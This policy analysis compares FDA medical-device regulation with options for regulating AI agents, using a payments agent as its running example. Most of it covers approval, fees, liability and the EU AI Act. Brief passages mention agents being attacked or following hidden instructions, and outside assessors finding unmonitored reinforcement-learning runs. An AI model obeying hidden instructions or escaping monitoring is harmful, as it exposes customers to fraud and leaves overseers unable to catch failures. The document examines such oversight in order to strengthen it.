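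Policy work on multi-agent systems is at an early stage. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework, prepared for the Australian government, on agents that operate across organisational boundaries. The legal writer Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that the legal frameworks now under development still assume a single agent. In medicine, *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* calls for research on how to regulate combinations of systems.

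### Which assumptions each tool depends on

| Device tool | What it assumes | How an agent can break the assumption | What a regulator can keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line test (advises or acts) | The maker sets the purpose, and a trained user checks the output | A customer connects a general assistant to the bank; the owner can't judge the payments | The test, applied to each permission, with evidence that real users catch errors |
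| Grading by independence and consequences | The purpose is known, and a wrong output harms an identifiable person | Small delays affect thousands of suppliers; several low-risk agents together do a high-risk job | The grid, applied to the whole system and to everyone it affects |
| Pre-release testing | Outputs have correct answers, failures are not deliberate, and the product works alone | Correct payments add up to a cash shortage; fraudsters search for weaknesses; other agents pass on errors | Tests of whole tasks and complete teams, with attacks that continue after release |
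| Change-control plan | The maker knows about each change and the purpose stays the same | Users find new purposes; another company's agent changes | Fixed tests before any planned change to the model, permissions or team |
| Surveillance | Someone notices the harm, connects it to the product and has a reason to report it | The customer benefits from the error; the harm comes from many small steps or several agents | Counts of use, shared logs and a way for outsiders to complain |

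## Choosing who applies the rules, and with what powers

Device makers give their test results to the FDA largely because the agency can keep their products off the market. No agency has that power over AI agents in general, so a developer who ignored the methods described so far would usually face no penalty.

### What the FDA's power rests on

The FDA's statute makes it illegal to sell a device that needs clearance without getting it, so the maker has to produce the evidence, and the FDA doesn't first have to prove that the device is dangerous. FDA inspectors can enter a factory and read its records, and refusing them is an offence. The agency can also issue public warning letters, order recalls and ask a court to seize products. These powers mostly work after something has gone wrong, and more slowly than refusing clearance.

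A statute also limits what an agency can regulate. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule that treated tests developed and run inside a single laboratory as devices. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025 because it considered such tests a professional service rather than a product. An agency that tried to extend an old law to AI agents could lose in the same way, so their regulator probably needs a law that names them.

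The second resource is money. Device makers have paid user fees since 2002, and in return the FDA commits to review deadlines. In fiscal year 2025 a standard 510(k) application cost $24,335 and a premarket approval application $540,783. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and the current programme expires in September 2027. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that the agency has negotiated agreements for fiscal years 2028 to 2032.

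The fees pay for the third resource, expert staff. Suppose developers submit 1,000 new agents a year, and each review takes 100 hours. At 1,700 working hours a year, the regulator needs about 59 reviewers. If a reviewer costs $200,000 a year, a fee of about $12,000 per agent would cover them. But if each agent needed a full review every month because its developer kept updating it, the regulator would need about 700 reviewers. Change-control plans reduce the number of full reviews, so they matter as much for the regulator's budget as for the developer's.

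### The FDA's staffing and policy in 2025 and 2026

The US health department announced in March 2025 that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but promised to spare reviewers and inspectors. A month earlier, it had dismissed some device reviewers who were still on probation, then asked many of them to return.

The agency hasn't fully recovered. Bilodeau (2026) reports more than 1,000 vacancies that November, but RAPS's *Tarver* describes the FDA's device centre as on a "recruiting tear" in October. The same month, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that some staff feared a new performance assessment would lead to more layoffs. The FDA announced a major reorganisation in July, according to RAPS, and in September a Senate committee scheduled a hearing for the president's nominee to lead the agency.

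Scott, Prebula and Kontos, partners at the law firm Hogan Lovells, write in *AI as health care* that the FDA's recent documents loosen oversight of low-risk products while asking for more evidence about the rest. They expect developers to have to test their products across representative populations and monitor them for drift. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's device centre plans to issue guidance on AI, among other subjects, in fiscal year 2027.

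The staffing trouble matters for the FDA's idea of accepting weaker evidence before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward, because agency staff have to read the monitoring reports and act on them. If the agency is short of staff, it would be replacing a check that companies can't avoid with one that may not happen.

### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt made the best-known early proposal for an agency to regulate algorithms. He argued that lawsuits come too late, and that an algorithm's harm may be spread over so many people, or be so hard to trace, that nobody sues. The agency would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are, set standards for them, and require approval before sale only for the most opaque and dangerous ones.

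Two research groups later studied the FDA to see what AI regulators could copy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommended regulating foundation models in a similar way to the FDA's high-risk devices. Developers would have to prove safety at set points and give regulators access to the models throughout development. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) was more cautious about copying the FDA's approach. It valued the FDA's approval requirement partly because it makes companies produce information that otherwise wouldn't exist. It also stressed that the FDA checks whether products are effective as well as safe. For the payments agent, that would mean showing that it pays suppliers more accurately than the clerk does.

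Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) is the most careful account of when approval works. Daniel Carpenter wrote a standard history of the FDA's power over drugs. He and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on experiments the developer must carry out. They find four places where it fits the most advanced AI models badly:

- It is hard to define the product that needs approval.
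- Nobody can list the possible harms, let alone put probabilities on them.
- Harm can spread from one system or user to others.
- Several companies share the work of building and running the system.

These problems are serious for a general-purpose model but milder for many agents. The payments agent is a definable product if the developer freezes its model, tools and permissions. Most of the harms it could cause are also familiar, such as sending money to the wrong account. The fourth problem remains, because the model supplier, the developer and the customer all affect what the agent does. Carpenter and Ezell's analysis therefore supports approval for some narrow agents that take actions, though they wrote about frontier models and don't draw this conclusion.

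Later proposals often move away from regulating products. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the regulator of frontier AI should oversee the company, because the risks depend on the company's behaviour as well as on any one model. Kim's proposal for a new FDA centre, by contrast, keeps product review. A regulator could combine the two approaches by supervising a model supplier as a company and still approving the payments agent as a product.

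### How well the objections hold up

#### Cost and delay

Review delays good products as well as keeping out bad ones. Suppose a company's clerks make 30 wrong payments a month, and a good agent would cut this to 10. During a three-month review, the company makes 60 wrong payments that the agent would have prevented. If the agent is bad and would add 100 wrong payments a month until someone switched it off after two months, a review that catches it prevents 200 wrong payments.

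If *p* is the share of bad agents among those submitted, review prevents more errors than it causes when 200*p* is greater than 60(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 23%. That is a high share, so for ordinary invoices this objection is fairly strong. It weakens quickly as the harm grows. If a bad agent would do ten times as much damage, review is worthwhile when about 3% of agents are bad. A regulator should therefore require approval only for agents that can do serious or irreversible harm, and use spending limits for the rest.

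#### Capture

A regulator may come to serve the companies it regulates, especially if they fund it. The FDA and the device industry negotiate the terms of the user fees that companies pay before Congress votes on them, and RAPS's *MDUFA VI* reports that the two sides have agreed on the wording for the next five-year programme.

There is some evidence that fee deadlines affect decisions. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA economists disputed some of the data. The next device-fee agreement aims for more consistent reviews rather than faster ones, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*.

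Private assessors aren't obviously better. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while holding a European certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a private assessor of the kind EU law calls a notified body. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits as well. If a regulator of agents relies on private assessors, it should choose the assessor itself, or at least stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one.

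#### Weak science

Regulators can require approval for AI agents before the science of testing them is mature, as happened with drugs. In 1962, when many drug trials were poor, Congress required evidence from well-controlled studies, which gave companies a reason to run better trials. Critics say approval makes no sense until someone knows how to test AI properly, and a poor test can do harm, because customers may take approval as proof of safety and check less. The sensible course is therefore to begin with tests that already give useful results, such as checking whether an agent can exceed its limits, and to state that approval is based only on those tests.

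#### Firms choosing the unregulated side

Medical experience supports this objection more than the others. Makers of electronic records left out useful features to avoid the FDA, and general chatbots answer medical questions without any review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warns that the FDA's new risk grid could have the same effect. If a small change in how a maker describes a product greatly changed the maker's duties, makers would design products to avoid the stricter duties rather than to reduce risk.

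Duties that rise gradually would help, as the Chamber suggests. So would a boundary that depends on something hard to disguise. A developer can describe its product as an office assistant, but the agent still can't pay anyone unless a bank accepts its instructions. A financial regulator could tell banks to accept payment instructions only from agents that meet its rules. Banks already hold licences that they could lose, which makes them more reliable gatekeepers than thousands of software companies. An agent that only sends emails or edits files has no equivalent gatekeeper.

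### What the FDA's commenters want

Much of the disagreement in the 500-odd comments on the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is about who should do the work and who should judge it.

The Chamber, whose members include both device makers and foundation model suppliers, accepts the two axes of the grid. But it wants them to guide how much evidence a maker needs, not to affect a device's legal class or route to market. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It points out that an app showing information for a later clinic visit is very different from one telling a patient to change a dose now. The example is fair, but the FDA's concern about patients who can't judge an answer remains.

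The American Medical Association also calls for risk-based oversight to protect patients "while supporting responsible medical device innovation". Few would object to that, but accountability is more disputed, and provider groups want developers to be held accountable.

Industry and medical groups have already argued about whether the FDA needs new powers. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes letters that followed an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued that existing powers were probably enough and that new ones could hold back progress. The American College of Radiology thought new legal powers might be necessary. It wanted software tested at each site that uses it, and asked for guidance on foundation models, with stricter expectations for riskier ones.

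According to Lenz, the FDA's ideas for testing before sale appear to fit its existing processes, but the agency may need new powers to carry out its ideas for monitoring after sale. If so, it could relax testing before sale without being sure it could enforce monitoring afterwards.

The commenters also differ over outside assessors. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could carry out parts of an assessment. AdvaMed had already objected to outside laboratories in its 2025 letter, arguing that they might duplicate the FDA's work and lack the context to evaluate a product properly. A laboratory with no experience of radiology departments could well misjudge a radiology tool, but the maker, which has the most context, also has the strongest reason to pass its own product.

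### Laws and standards that already apply to agents

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general law for agents, though it has no separate category for them. An agent is high-risk if it performs a task listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's credit, or if it is part of certain regulated products. Its provider must manage risks, keep technical documents, build in logging and human oversight, and meet standards for accuracy and security. For most listed tasks, the provider assesses its own compliance. National authorities can demand documents and order a system off the market.

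After a postponement, the Act's high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed jobs and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's rules for suppliers of general-purpose models are already in force.

Medical software falls under both the AI Act and EU device law. It is high-risk under the Act if device law requires a notified body to check it, as is the case for most software that informs treatment. The notified body can check compliance with both laws in one assessment, but makers still complain of duplication. Under the Commission's December 2025 proposal, the Act's high-risk requirements would largely stop applying directly to devices.

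Singapore took a lighter approach, with a voluntary framework. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises companies to limit an agent's tools and permissions before use, name the people accountable for it, set points where a person must approve an action, and train users. It also warns about automation bias. This advice closely matches what medicine has learned.

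In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US federal standards agency NIST, began an initiative on agent standards. Its subjects include how an agent can prove both its identity and who authorised it. A bank would need such a standard before it could treat agents differently from people. Such standards are voluntary, but a regulator can require them or accept them as evidence, as the FDA does with many technical standards for medical devices.

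US states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both laws target catastrophic risks from frontier models, so neither would do much about a faulty payments agent. A December 2025 executive order also directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

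No authority in any of these places can currently refuse a payments agent entry to the market.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Two AI companies have recently given outsiders internal access without any law requiring it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of employees, and compared them to resident bank examiners. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

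The comparison with banks is apt in one respect. The largest US banks have government examiners who work with them all year and look at the whole company, whereas the FDA mostly looks at one product at a time. But bank examiners have legal powers that these assessors lack:

| | Device approval | Bank supervision | Assessors at AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basis for access | Law | Law | The company's agreement |
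| What they examine | A product, mainly before sale | The whole company, all year | Models, safeguards and research, within agreed terms |
| Power to stop something | Can refuse sale | Can order changes and restrict business | None |
| Who sees the findings | The public sees a summary | Mostly confidential | The public, after the company's redactions |

The access has already been informative. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help others speed up their own work, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

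In an earlier three-week test at OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found that the company wasn't monitoring its training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since begun to monitor these runs for its most capable models. An approval test of the finished product would probably have missed the lack of monitoring.

Banking also shows that supervisors need to act on the problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors hadn't acted forcefully enough. Assessors with no power to act are in an even weaker position, since the company they assess can end the arrangement.

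Assessors at the model supplier would be useful for the payments agent, but they would be too far removed from how customers use it. They might learn that a new model follows hidden instructions more often, but they wouldn't see that a customer had raised the spending limit to $50,000 and left one clerk in charge.

### Who answers for an agent's mistake

Device law puts most of the responsibility on the maker of the finished product, even if the product builds on someone else's model. Hall Render explains that a supplier that gave the FDA a master file about its model wouldn't become the sponsor of any device. This gives the regulator one company to hold accountable, but that company may not control the part that fails.

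RAPS reports that the FDA's advisers disagreed at their November 2024 meeting over whether makers or health systems should be accountable, and that some doubted the FDA should be involved at all, because it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. One panel member, Peter Elkin, thought local governance probably mattered more than national governance, since values are often local. A hospital knows its own patients and staff best, but many hospitals lack the means to test a model.

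It helps to start with what each party can change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), divides an agent's authority into access to data, rights to draw inferences, rights to use tools and rights to take actions. With the payments agent, the developer decides which tools it can use at all, but the customer grants it the right to pay. The duties could follow from that:

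| Party | What it controls | What a regulator could require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model supplier | The model, its safety filters and when old versions end | Notice of changes and disclosure of known failures |
| Developer | Instructions, available tools and tests | Evidence that the finished agent is safe in the configurations it offers; incident reports |
| Customer | Permissions, spending limits and the clerk's workload | Use within a tested configuration; sharing of outcomes |
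| Clerk | Approval of single payments | Honest review in the time allowed; reports of faults |

Under the EU's AI Act, a customer that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This rule suits general assistants. If a company connected a general assistant to its recruitment system and had it reject applicants, the company would have to meet the high-risk requirements instead of the assistant's maker. This is fair if the customer knew what it was doing, but a small firm may not realize that one new connection made it a provider. Regulators could require the assistant's maker to display a warning before a customer makes such a connection.

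#### When approval blocks a lawsuit

Regulation also affects who can sue. US device law bars states from adding their own requirements to the federal ones for a device. The Supreme Court has applied this bar to injury claims, because a jury's verdict can work like a requirement.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with premarket approval had burst in a patient's artery. The court blocked the claims that its design and labelling were unsafe, because the FDA had already weighed the catheter's risks against its benefits and a jury would have been redoing that judgement. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), about a pacemaker part with 510(k) clearance, the court let the patient's claims go ahead because the FDA had compared the part with an older product and had not decided that it was safe. Patients can still sue over an approved device if the maker broke the FDA's requirements and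 state law imposes the same duty.

Only about 1.3% of the AI devices on the FDA's list have premarket approval, which can block state-law claims. Courts can still hear those claims about most of the other devices, though the law on De Novo devices is less settled.

The two cases rest on a sound principle, that a maker gets more protection from lawsuits if the agency has examined its product more thoroughly. Developers of agents will probably ask for similar protection, and they can reasonably argue that 50 states shouldn't each impose a different design. But a regulator should refuse this protection to any developer that assessed itself or only showed that its agent resembled an older one. Otherwise someone injured by an agent would have no claim, even though the regulator had never properly reviewed it.

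#### Why lawsuits do less for the payments agent

Injury law developed around physical harm, whereas the harm the payments agent causes is mostly financial. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses and leave the parties to rely on their contract, which probably favours the developer.

Suppose the agent sends $50,000 to a fraudster. If the payment passed the security checks that the company had agreed with its bank, and those checks were commercially reasonable, the company generally bears the loss. It can seek compensation from the developer, but their contract limits the developer's liability to 12 months of fees. At $2,000 a month, the company can recover at most $24,000. It may have no contract with the model supplier. If the payment was meant for a vendor, the company still owes that vendor $50,000.

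New laws only partly change this. California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the injured party still has to prove the rest of its case. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but it doesn't cover a company's lost payments.

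A regulator could fill some of the gap by forbidding developers to limit their liability when an agent goes beyond what it was approved to do, or by requiring insurance. Insurers would then want logs and error rates before setting a price, which would give developers another reason to collect them. But prices would be unreliable at first, because a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.
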